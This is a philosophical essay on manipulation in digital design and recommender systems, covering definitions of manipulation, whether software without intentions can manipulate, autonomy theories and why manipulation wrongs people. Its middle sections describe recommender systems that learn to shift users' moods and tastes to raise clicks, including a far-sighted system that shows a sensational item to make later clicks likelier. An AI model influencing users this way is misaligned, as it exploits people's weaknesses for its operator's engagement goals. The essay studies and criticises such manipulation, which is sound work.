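Autoplay and the declared default partly bypass reason because both can influence people who never think about them. It is unclear whether the false notice counts as pressure, because it makes customers hurry but the website doesn't penalise anyone who waits. Repeated requests to turn on notifications induce a mistake only if the user gives in while still thinking that she should refuse. If the requests have become worse than the notifications would be, agreeing is sensible.

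The ranked list with honest reasons is not manipulative under any of the seven accounts, while the false notice and the advert are both clearly manipulative under five. Few philosophers defend the other two accounts, strict bypassing and pressure, as complete definitions. The main disagreements are about autoplay and the repeated requests.

The accounts agree about the advert, but they could disagree if the platform added the label "You are seeing this because you seem unhappy." Susser and colleagues' definition would probably no longer apply, because the influence would not be hidden. The trickery and mistake accounts would still condemn the advert if the girl bought the pills because she felt worthless. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Imagining disclosure is useful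 for the other designs too. The hotel's notice would stop working as soon as customers learned that forty rooms were free. The delivery default already comes with its explanation. Autoplay would probably still work on a tired viewer who knew exactly how it worked, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on secrecy.

Whether autoplay is manipulative depends, as with infinite scroll, on whether the particular viewer wants to stop. This difficulty seldom arises between two people, because a person who flatters or nags a friend usually has some idea of what that friend wants. A video service applies one design to millions of people and records only that they kept watching. Asking how many viewers autoplay keeps watching after they have decided to stop may therefore be more useful than asking whether it is manipulative.

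The disagreement over repeated requests comes from a simpler question, whether an influence can be manipulative when nothing about it is hidden. This question matters more online than offline because a friend who asked for the same favour every day would soon feel embarrassed, while a company can send a daily request to every user at almost no cost.

A definition can also combine several criteria. *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (Ienca, 2023) requires intention, a lack of transparency, a violation of autonomy and an "asymmetry of outcome", roughly that the influencer gains at the target's expense. The diet-pill advert meets all four. The notification requests don't count as manipulation under this definition because they are transparent, however much the company gains from them. Adding criteria reduces the risk of wrongly calling a design manipulative, but it also excludes more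 of the disputed designs.

### Does practical ethics need a definition?

Barnhill's 2022 chapter applies several accounts of manipulation to a real campaign. In 2012 Barack Obama's team built a database of potential supporters and sent them information about his positions on the issues they cared about most. If everything in the messages was true, this was not psychological manipulation on Faden and Beauchamp's account, because it improved voters' understanding. On Sunstein's account, the answer still depends on whether thinking about a few chosen issues is sufficient reflection, and on Noggle's, it depends on how broadly informed a voter should be. The dispute about whether the campaign manipulated people therefore becomes a dispute about what voters ought to know, which people could have without using the word "manipulation".

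She gives three reasons why philosophers should not spend their time deciding what is "really" manipulation. They are unlikely to agree on a definition. What matters in practice is whether an influence is objectionable, in what way, and who should do something about it. And a strict definition may exclude influences that people were right to complain about. For example, if manipulation had to be covert, a political advertisement that openly stirred up racist fear would be left out of the discussion just because its critics had called it manipulation.

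Barnhill suggests treating an accusation of manipulation as a sign that something may be wrong, then asking whether the influence is covert, whether it misleads even if it is true, whether it plays on a weakness, and whether the situation calls for more reflection than it allows. She also recommends looking beyond individuals. For example, fake accounts can make a candidate seem more popular than she is, which may win her real supporters. This distorts the process by which public opinion normally forms, even if each voter is only slightly misled.

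Others think that doing without a definition causes problems. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who use the word differently may not notice that they are arguing about different things. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, argues that liberal thinkers have developed principles against coercion but have paid much less attention to manipulation, and that they need a clear conception of it to correct this. Sunstein takes a middle position, offering an approximate definition meant for use in law.

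Barnhill's approach works well for examining a particular design. The daily notification request is neither covert nor misleading, but it may still wear people down. A company could investigate this by asking users who accepted on the first day and users who accepted on the thirtieth whether, a week later, they wanted the notifications. If most of the late group did not, the company would have a reason to change the design, even in the view of someone who thinks an open request can never be manipulation. But Barnhill's questions do not determine how many unwanted acceptances are too many. A company or regulator that had to set a limit would need to justify it, whether or not it called the design manipulative.

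## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Someone chose each of the six designs and knew why it worked, but ranking systems often have no such person behind them. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who opens a social media app one evening and sees many photos of her friends at parties. She grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two for a band she vaguely likes. The software has learned that people with profiles like hers tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening. This can happen without anyone at the company planning the sequence or even knowing about it. If an advertiser had arranged it by hand, it would look much like the diet-pill advert.

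### Where the intention could be

Most definitions of manipulation require an intention. Those quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy from Hanna, Gorin, Renzo and Whitfield all contain "intentional", "intentionally" or "deliberately". Graff gives a good reason for requiring one. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon, who knows nothing about her mood, happens to message her at the same moment to suggest the concert. Her mood affects her answer just as much, but nobody would accuse Brandon of manipulating her.

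In the case of the app, Graff considers three places where the intention might be and finds problems with each:

- **The company.** Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence. Google has advised app makers to "consider multiple monetization models". That shows an interest in revenue, not a plan to manipulate anyone.
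- **Its staff.** Each employee may truthfully say that they did not foresee the sequence, and people cannot intend what they do not foresee.
- **The software.** Whether software can have intentions at all is disputed.

Noggle's 1996 account adds another obstacle to calling a ranking system manipulative, because on that account influence is assessed by the influencer's own ideals. Werner mentions Barnhill's example of Maria, an extreme narcissist who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people. A ranking system likewise has no ideal for Alice's desires, so it cannot knowingly lead her away from one.

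One could conclude that such systems do not manipulate anybody and that only people do, sometimes using software. This need not excuse the company, since an influence can be harmful or unfair without being manipulative. But this view oddly implies that if an engineer noticed the party-photo sequence and deliberately left it running, Alice's feed would become manipulative even though nothing on her screen had changed.

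### Unconscious intent and recklessness

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, discuss two philosophers who set weaker conditions for being a manipulator. Marcia Baron holds that manipulators must intend to get someone to do something, and must show too little concern for that person as an agent, but need not think of their actions as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues summarise this as having an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. Kate Manne adds that the intention can be unconscious. Her example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but Manne thinks she is manipulating them.

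Manne's addition doesn't help with software, because an unconscious motive still needs a mind. Baron's view is more useful, because it can apply to the people who build the software. A product team intends people to watch more, and it may not care how the software achieves this. The team could then be manipulating viewers through a pattern it never planned.

Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so whether a team is reckless depends on what it knows. If a team launches a new ranking model with no sign of trouble, and the model keeps tired people watching, the team has made a mistake but has not been reckless. It becomes reckless if it then learns that most of the extra viewing comes from people who had set a bedtime reminder, and keeps the model because total viewing is up.

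Graff proposes a lower standard, negligence, which also covers a company that should have known about the risk but didn't. On this view, online influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Graff leaves open whether to call this manipulation. A critic using this standard would have to say what autonomy is and how a feed endangers it, but would not have to prove what anyone at the company was thinking.

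An attitude is not enough to identify manipulation, however, because the kind of influence also matters. Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much or in the wrong ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being told they are unwelcome also steers others too much, but isn't manipulating them.

### Judging the influence instead of the influencer

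Some definitions of manipulation leave out the influencer's state of mind. Barnhill's 2014 definition, for instance, describes only what happens to the target. Allen Wood argues that advertising as an institution can manipulate people, even though an institution has no state of mind.

But accidents may then count as manipulation too. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who has superstitiously avoided cracks in the pavement since childhood. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack and so acquires a false belief, a groundless fear and a pointless desire to step around it. The mud has made her beliefs, emotions and desires worse, but it has not manipulated her.

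They therefore propose that a behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The mud fails this condition, since its effect on Jane has nothing to do with why it looks like a crack. Joan's behaviour meets it, since she gives the presents partly because such presents make neglectful relatives feel guilty. Alice's feed appears to meet it and Brandon's message does not, which is the result most people would want.

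Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but objects that usually nobody can explain why a complex learning system produced a particular output. A rough explanation is often available, such as that the feed shows party photos because they lead to clicks on the advertisement. It is harder to tell why they lead to clicks. The photos may make people dissatisfied, or they may simply remind people that they enjoy going out, which would be innocent. A company could investigate by showing some users a plain list of local concerts instead. If the list produced just as many clicks, dissatisfaction would be a less likely explanation.

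Pepp and colleagues do not insist that "manipulation" already has this meaning. They also consider whether "manipulative machine" is loose talk, like saying that a thermometer tells people the temperature. Such talk might help people predict what a system will do, or open the system to criticism and regulation. It might also lead them to look for motives that don't exist.

They find it most promising to adopt whichever concept of manipulation is most useful. Streaks of mud are too numerous and varied to be worth guarding against, but a system that keeps whatever works will influence people in the same way repeatedly. A concept that doesn't involve intentions would also spare regulators from guessing what somebody intended. This is a good argument for regulating such systems by their effects, but a weaker one for calling them manipulative, because many people will still hear the word as an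 accusation of bad motives.

Sven Nyholm, in the same collection, avoids that accusation by describing some technologies as "manipulation-like". Manipulativeness is a vice for which people are responsible, and he thinks no current technology is responsible for anything. Nobody can sensibly blame a self-driving car for its route, for example, even though it can find its own way across a city. Still, a robot designed to seem in love with its owner can deceive him and play on his emotions, much as a human manipulator would.

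Nyholm adds that technologies can belong to human–machine teams that manipulate people. The humans set the goals, monitor the system and update it, while the software may do most of the work. This account fits a company that watches its feed closely and likes the results. It fits Alice's case less well if nobody has noticed the sequence, because the humans then contribute only a general wish for more clicks.

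### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, holds that a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. A manipulator can be careless in this sense and still plan meticulously, as Iago does when he chooses every word only for its effect on Othello. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants to communicate something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

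The 2021 definition still requires an aim, so someone must still be found who has one. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function, and renames carelessness "indifference" because the old word suggested laziness. Making a subscription hard to cancel on a website has the function of keeping customers, which explains the design whatever any individual designer intended. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people engaged. Klenk argues that it is indifferent because the aim of showing viewers reasons to watch plays no part in how it chooses videos. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, an earlier post in the same series, describes such influence as non-accidental but not necessarily intentional.

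This account also covers an app that asks users every day to turn on notifications. The app repeats the request because repetition works, not because users have any new reason to agree.

Many real ranking formulas penalise clickbait and low-quality news, so they are not obviously indifferent. On Klenk's account, the reason for the penalties matters. If a company added them only because users who feel cheated eventually leave, they are one more means of keeping people engaged. Klenk accepts the same conclusion about people. He cites Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election, and he counts her as manipulative.

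That conclusion makes the account very broad. A film service that gives honest reasons for its recommendations would be manipulating its users if it gave those reasons only because a test had shown that they increase viewing. So would a shopkeeper who arranges a window display purely to draw people in, or a parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making a game of it.

Klenk replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is not wrong by definition and is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children, so counting many ordinary influences as manipulation does not condemn them. The reply is consistent, but it makes the verdict on YouTube less informative. If shop windows also manipulate people, a critic of YouTube's feed still has to explain what is wrong with it. In 2024, Klenk acknowledged that it remains a key challenge to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

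He suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. A video service could try this by comparing its usual ranking with one trained on viewers' later judgements of which videos were worth their time. If the two rankings were nearly the same, the complaint of indifference would matter much less in practice.

In a 2022 chapter, Klenk starts from the person influenced and argues that their behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the cause has a mind. Othello would have had the same complaint if Iago had been a robot, but if a bad dream had convinced him that his wife was unfaithful, his jealousy would have been tragic but not manipulated. On this view, whether the feed manipulated Alice depends on whether it wronged her, which depends on what a company owes its users.

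### Testing software for intent

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intent that software could satisfy without having a human-like mind. Carroll and colleagues summarise two of them. Henry Ashton, drawing on criminal law, gives four conditions for a system to intend a result. The table applies these conditions to the three-step example of calm and sensational items, in which one sensational item raised the probability that a user would click each later one from 0.5 to 0.8. The question is whether a system intended this change in the user's taste when it showed her a sensational item first.

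| Ashton's condition | Far-sighted system | Short-sighted system that shows the item by accident |
|---|---|---|
| It could have acted differently | Yes, by showing a calm item | Yes, by showing a calm item |
| It can observe the result | Yes, in click rates across many users | Yes, in click rates across many users |
| It foresees that the action will cause the result | Yes, if its model of users includes the change | No, it predicts only the next click |
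| The result benefits it | Yes, it expects 2.1 clicks instead of at most 1.9 | No, it counts only the next click |

The far-sighted system intended the change if it met the third condition, which is the hardest to check. Some reinforcement learning systems have no explicit model of users. They may learn only that starting with a sensational item is worth 2.1 and starting with a calm one is worth 1.9, without representing the user's taste separately. Carroll and colleagues hope that tools for examining the inside of a model will eventually help.

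Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any other. By this standard, the far-sighted system intends to show the sensational item, but a short-sighted system that picks a calm item also intends its choice. In this rough form, the definition determines which actions a system intends but not which of their effects it intends.

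A behavioural test doesn't require looking inside the system. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. This is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's condition for exploiting user tampering, which the far-sighted system meets. That is strong evidence that the system pursued the change in the user's taste, but not that it manipulated her, since she might welcome the change.

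### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation by AI systems. They say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status.

Alice's feed has an incentive to affect her mood, because her clicks depend on it, and a causal influence diagram could show this. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on its incentive, and a system with random settings could, by a very unlikely coincidence, do exactly what a skilled manipulator would.

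Learning systems often try out items at random, and one of these might happen to exploit somebody's weakness. Requiring intent helps to keep a single accident like this from counting as manipulation, but researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because the question may prompt them to agree that the system changed them, and even engineers do not fully understand what their models do. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence is persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know but don't agree. The claim about coercion seems wrong. A user who is tired of an app's daily requests knows what it is doing and wishes it would stop, but nobody is coercing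 her.

Harm is the most contested dimension. One proposal is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. If Alice has a wonderful evening at the concert, the feed did not harm her by this measure, however it got her to go. Some researchers leave harm out and count all intentional influence as manipulation. That would include a tutoring program that does its job by choosing the order of maths exercises to change what students believe.

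Carroll and colleagues do not combine the dimensions into a definition, but the dimensions make it easier to see what evidence is missing. For Alice's feed, the incentive is clear and the influence is probably covert, while intent would need testing and harm depends partly on how her evening turns out. Carroll and colleagues think precautions such as audits are probably justified even without an agreed definition.

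### Who answers for it

In the simplest case, a choice architect picks the design most likely to achieve some objective. An autonomous choice architect is software that does this. Alice's app has one, which selects a few posts from a huge number in the time the app takes to load. No employee could check every selection, and the engineers could not have predicted this one, so it can look as if nobody is responsible for it.

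But people decided that the software should maximise clicks. They also chose what data it could use, released it to the public and kept the power to change it. They can be responsible for those decisions even if they did not foresee what Alice would see. Carroll and colleagues likewise hold that designers remain responsible for safety even when systems act unpredictably.

That responsibility is harder to divide among the people involved. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is emergent and resembles collective action more than one person's plan. Graff quotes a related point from Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, that a harm can be foreseeable to a group even if no individual in it could reasonably have foreseen it. At Alice's app, one team might know that party photos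 make some users unhappy, and another that unhappy users buy more tickets. A third might connect the two systems without knowing either fact. None of these teams planned what happened to Alice, but the company could have assigned someone to put the facts together.

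## Autonomy and the wrong of manipulation

Holding the company responsible for what happened to Alice makes sense only if something wrong happened to her. The usual complaint is that a feed like hers interferes with autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone's values and reasons her own, so the same feed can look harmless on one theory and bad on another.

### Desires that a person endorses

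In 1971 Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on second-order desires. One of his examples is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt calls the addict who takes the drug anyway a "passive bystander" to the forces that move him. At half past eleven, the woman on the sofa is in a milder version of his position. On this theory, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to act on, so a feed that serves those desires does not reduce a user's autonomy, however the company chose the videos.

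Other philosophers in this family look for something steadier than a second-order desire. Gary Watson appeals to judgements about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman to long-term plans. Their accounts can explain what is wrong when a woman training for a marathon stays up watching videos, even if she has never formed a desire about her desire to watch.

However, an outside influence could have produced the endorsement as well as the desire. Gerald Dworkin therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has shaped a person's endorsement by methods that undermine her ability to reflect. In 1991, John Christman added that the person must not have resisted the desire's development, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to it. Cadelo (2024), in *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy*, notes that Christman also requires that the person be minimally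 rational and that nothing inhibited her critical reflection while the desire was forming. False beliefs alone do not prevent her from being autonomous.

Suppose one man came to love cooking because he lingered on a few recipes and his feed supplied more. Another took up gambling after his feed filled with betting videos in the weeks after he lost his job. If each saw a replay of everything his feed had recommended that year, the first would probably not mind, but the second might be appalled even though he still enjoys betting. Frankfurt's theory treats the two men alike if both endorse their new tastes, while Christman's can distinguish them by how they react to the way those tastes formed.

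### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead whether a person grasps the relevant reasons and can act on them. We can test this by varying the reasons. The woman on the sofa would surely stop watching if her child cried. She might also stop if she had a flight at six the next morning, but not if she had an ordinary working day. If so, she responds to strong reasons but not to weaker ones, which suggests that this kind of autonomy comes in degrees.

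On this approach, people can lack autonomy even if they fully endorse what they do. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up admiring his father and becomes just as cruel. JoJo has no inner conflict, but his upbringing has left him unable to see why cruelty is wrong. A feed could do something similar on a smaller scale if it left a user unable to recognise good evidence against her views. It could also make her more responsive to reasons by showing her evidence she would not otherwise have found.

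The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which reasons are good. Every adult has also been shaped by outside influences, and it is hard to explain, without being arbitrary, why some damage autonomy and others are just part of growing up.

### Autonomy and other people

Feminist philosophers have objected that these theories treat people as if they formed their values alone. On relational theories, autonomy also depends on a person's social circumstances. Marina Oshana argues that autonomous people must have relationships that let them pursue their goals in reasonable security, as well as a relevant range of options.

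A musician who gets all her bookings through one social media app might decide, with good reason, to post every day because her bookings fall when she stops. She would pass the tests of endorsement and responsiveness to reasons. On a relational theory, she may still lack autonomy, because she could not leave the app without losing her living, whatever ranking formula it used.

Relational theories also draw attention to what a feed leaves out. Cadelo points out that clicks always come from the user's present self, so a profile built from them is unlikely to reflect what she hopes to become. But a demanding relational theory can wrongly imply that people lack autonomy. A monk who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought gives up most of his options, but many people would still consider him autonomous.

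### Brown on authenticity

Brown divides authenticity, or being one's true self, into several dimensions and examines two. Volitional alignment, an idea from Frankfurt, means acting on desires one endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form suitable ones. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but wants to paint. She needs self-understanding to find out why she is unhappy, and volitional alignment to do something about it.

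Brown argues that feeds cause misalignment by design, because the behavioural signals they learn from reveal little about users' second-order desires. The argument is strongest for users whose habits and values conflict. If someone watches only what she thinks is worth watching, her viewing history accurately reflects both her habits and her values.

Feeds may nevertheless help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown also invents Hao, a man long married to a woman, whose feed prompts him to think about what his bisexuality means to him. Brown thinks a feed can help people learn about themselves, as friends and relatives often do, partly because it records things that people don't tell their friends.

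Casey Doyle objects that people who let algorithms tell them what they feel or want stop making up their own minds. His example is a wristband that infers its wearer's mood from her voice. It would be odd for her to give the wristband's reading as her reason for saying she is angry. Brown replies that Hao and House did not defer in this way, because their feeds led them to ask a question that they then answered themselves.

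A more damaging problem is that users rarely know why they see what they see. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of the part of London where she lives, in which case she is trying to overcome a side of herself that doesn't exist. Hao's conclusion is safer, because he already knew he was bisexual and used the feed only as a prompt.

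### Three threats to autonomy

Bonicalzi and colleagues identify three ways recommender systems can threaten autonomy. They accept that outside influence is normal and often helpful, so they do not count influence alone as a threat.

Manipulation and deception are one threat to autonomy. They can lead people to act on motives they would have rejected with more time or thought, which damages autonomy as endorsement. They can also bypass reflection altogether, which damages responsiveness to reasons.

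A recommender system can also reshape a user's identity. It assigns her to categories, shows her items that suit them and treats her response as confirmation. Someone who once enjoyed a few true-crime videos may come to think of herself as a true-crime fan. Bonicalzi and colleagues concede that people are often wrong about themselves, so the system's picture of a user may be more accurate than her own. They worry most when the categories serve a company's interests more than the user's, and when engrossing content leaves young people too little time and attention for the rest of their lives.

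The remaining threat is to knowledge and critical thinking. Feeds can spread appealing falsehoods and show people so much of the same thing that they lose practice in dealing with disagreement. But Bonicalzi and colleagues reject the ideal of a person who does all her own research. Nobody has time to check everything, so it is often most rational to rely on experts. A feed that filtered out unreliable sources would support autonomy, even though its users would do less checking themselves.

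### A preference that the feed produced and the user endorses

Suppose that after a year of late-night videos the woman on the sofa no longer wants to stop at eleven. She has thought about it and now considers her old bedtime fussy. Her desires are in harmony, so on Frankfurt's theory she is autonomous. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, describes the standard objection that this theory makes autonomy depend only on a person's psychology at the time of action, so someone could meet Frankfurt's conditions because a manipulator had arranged it.

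*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, by De Marco and Cyr, discusses two killers whom Alfred Mele uses to illustrate the objection. When he was young, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, which he worked to get rid of. Sally was kind until brainwashers gave her values like Chuck's overnight. Both now kill wholeheartedly, yet most people hold Chuck responsible and hesitate about Sally. The difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

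Sally would seem no more responsible if a freak natural event, rather than another agent, had changed her brain in the same way. This suggests that her responsibility depends on whether the change bypassed her ability to control her own mind, not on whether an agent caused it. This explanation is also easier to apply to a feed, where there may be no manipulator.

Unlike Sally, the woman on the sofa had a year to notice the change, talk to friends about it or delete the app, so her new preference looks more like an ordinary acquired taste. It looks less like one if the feed influenced her mainly when she was too tired to reflect. Christman's condition makes the same facts relevant, but it is hard to apply because neither her approval today nor her likely objection a year ago is a reliable guide.

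It would help to know how she responds to reasons now. If she still goes to bed early before a flight, and would reconsider if her work suffered, she has probably changed her mind in the ordinary way. If no downside would make her reconsider, her endorsement means less.

Outsiders should be careful not to infer manipulation just because people choose badly. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about manipulative selling, the critic Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using a theory of autonomy to dismiss other people's autonomous choices would be unjust.

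### Does manipulation undermine autonomy?

In 2005 Sarah Buss challenged the seemingly natural explanation that manipulation is wrong because it interferes with autonomous choice. She argued that the duty not to manipulate or deceive has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy", since manipulators usually leave their victims able to choose and rely on them to do so. She added that an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation, because some of it is harmless or valuable. Her main example is romance, in which people try to seem more mysterious or less anxious than they are, and might never fall in love if they didn't.

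Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer the first part by distinguishing the ability to choose from the ability to get what one has chosen. A traveller who wants the best room for her money still makes a choice after reading a false "only two left" notice. But the notice makes her less able to carry out her plan, which can reasonably count as a loss of autonomy. This answer requires a broader idea of autonomy than Christman's, since on his account false beliefs alone do not reduce autonomy.

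Manipulation may not be wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it. Lovers, for example, generally know that the other person is putting on a show, and they do the same. This defence would not apply to a dating app that delayed promising matches to keep people subscribed, because its users have not agreed to the delay and have no comparable way of influencing the company.

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish autonomy as a capacity from the right to have others treat one as autonomous. This distinction also helps answer Buss. An experienced user who sees through a misleading advertisement keeps her capacity intact, but the advertiser has still failed to respect her right. The wrong of manipulation can therefore concern autonomy even when the victim's capacity is undiminished. This explanation relies largely on respect, an idea Buss also uses. In her view, a manipulator treats the other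 person as a character in a plot and not as an equal.

### Harm, and treating people as devices

Manipulation often harms people, which makes it worse, but harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because many people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues more broadly from welfare that manipulators displace people's choices about their own lives. Such choices usually deserve protection because people know things about their lives that others don't. For example, a video service may predict what a viewer will click better than she can, without having any information about what she has to do the next morning.

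Noggle's theory that manipulation induces mistakes also explains why manipulation is bad, since mistakes are bad. One objection is that people feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but do not usually feel that way about having made a mistake.

That feeling is easier to explain if the manipulator has treated the person as a device. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. This resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people also use bus drivers to get to work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that using someone in this sense implies no disapproval. Kant's principle would also condemn too much if respect required purely intellectual argument, because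 nobody could then decently appeal to another person's feelings.

Massimo Renzo's version of the Kantian argument avoids that result. He argues that a manipulator takes over someone's capacity to act for reasons and turns it against itself. The hotel with the false notice uses its customer's reasoning for its own ends, and Kant considers the capacity to act for reasons central to a person's humanity.

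Renzo's explanation fits autoplay less well, because the hotel needs its customer to think, while autoplay works best when the viewer doesn't. One could say that the service exploits a lapse in her agency, but that is a different complaint from saying that it turns her agency against her.

### Gibert's reductive view

Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to someone's reasoning. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets out her examples and replies to them. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping he will take foolish risks. A police negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. All three make the other person reason worse, yet Gibert thinks none of them wrongs that person.

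She concludes that manipulation is wrong only if, and because, it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. In her summary, which Soziopolis reproduces, she explains that people sometimes call these "autonomy rights", although they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

Gibert's view would require critics of a digital design to name the right it breaches. The false hotel notice plausibly breaches a right not to be misled. The advertiser who targets a girl's low mood may breach her right to privacy. It is much harder to name a right that autoplay breaches, and if there is none, on this view autoplay does not wrong anybody by manipulating them.

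Parmer doubts that Gibert's examples prove her point. The negotiator owes the hostage taker no apology, but neither do the police who lock him up, and locking people up is still wrong unless something justifies it. Tactics in sport and bargaining are morally controversial, and Parmer thinks that those that are acceptable may be so because competitors share conventions that make the activity better for everyone. This reply makes it harder to excuse feeds by comparing them to games, because basketball players know that opponents will try to unsettle them and can do the same in return, whereas most people do not open a video app to compete with its designers.

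Parmer also challenges Gibert over a case in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will give up on Sue. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc without a general theory of such rights, and adds that people constantly complain about manipulation itself. If they are all mistaken about the real wrong, Gibert needs to explain why. One of these rights might also turn out to be a right against manipulation, in which case philosophers would still need to define manipulation.

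### Manipulation that helps someone keep a resolution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided autonomously to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, such as exaggerating how disappointed her family would be. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, and few people would condemn him overall. Yet it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help.

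If that is right, his tactic was pro tanto wrong, and anyone who explains the wrong of manipulation in terms of autonomy has to say how. One response is that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy for an evening to protect it in the longer term. Another is to deny that he did anything even slightly wrong. Renzo argues that Irving still imposed an end on her, because he took her happiness as his goal but did not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

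If manipulation were always wrong, whatever the consequences, Irving would have acted wrongly, but hardly anyone defends this view. A milder view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning that it is wrong by default but in some circumstances there is no objection to it at all. If manipulation is instead pro tanto wrong, the wrong can be outweighed but never disappears, so there is a reason to look for another method even when manipulation is justified. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel, as when a footballer feints. In other situations the wrong remains, but something more important outweighs it.

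An app could put the woman on the sofa in each of these positions. Suppose that at eleven it falsely tells her its servers are down, because it has inferred that she wants to sleep. If a plain reminder would have worked, the lie was wrong. If only the lie would have worked and she badly needed the sleep, it may have been justified but regrettable. If she had asked the app last week to invent an excuse every night, it is hard to see anything wrong with the lie.

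Cohen denies even that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. The lack of a single feature that makes every case wrong does not prove him right, since each case might be wrong for one reason or another. Tact is stronger evidence for his view, because he counts it as manipulation and some of it seems to have nothing wrong with it.

Circumstances also matter because people in different relationships owe each other different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships than to larger ones, and she has attributed the wrong of some manipulation to breaching the terms of a relationship. Irving can appeal to years of friendship with Tonya, whereas a company that profits from its users' attention has a weaker claim to know and want what is best for them.

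### When giving reasons is wrong

Some philosophers now argue that rational persuasion, treated so far as the innocent alternative to manipulation, can also be pro tanto wrong, even in its plainest form. In that form, one person tries to change another's attitude only by stating facts that really count in favour of the change, and succeeds because the other person recognises those facts as reasons.

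Mills describes a politician who talks about jobs in a town hit by recession and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, without telling the second audience that he plans to cut AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. But the politician omitted what he thought would lose him votes, and his listeners might reasonably have expected to hear about the cut. Even if every reason he gave them was good, he may have misled them. Online targeting makes misleading by omission easier, because software can find the people most likely to respond to each message, and they may never see what the other groups saw.

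True statements can also support a false conclusion. Someone who knows that a shop has closed early can truthfully say that it is usually open at this hour and that the sign in the window lists it as open. A website can do the same on a larger scale by collecting only the evidence against human-caused climate change. One could object that this is deception, not rational persuasion, but that objection doesn't apply when the persuader is sincere and the conclusion is true.

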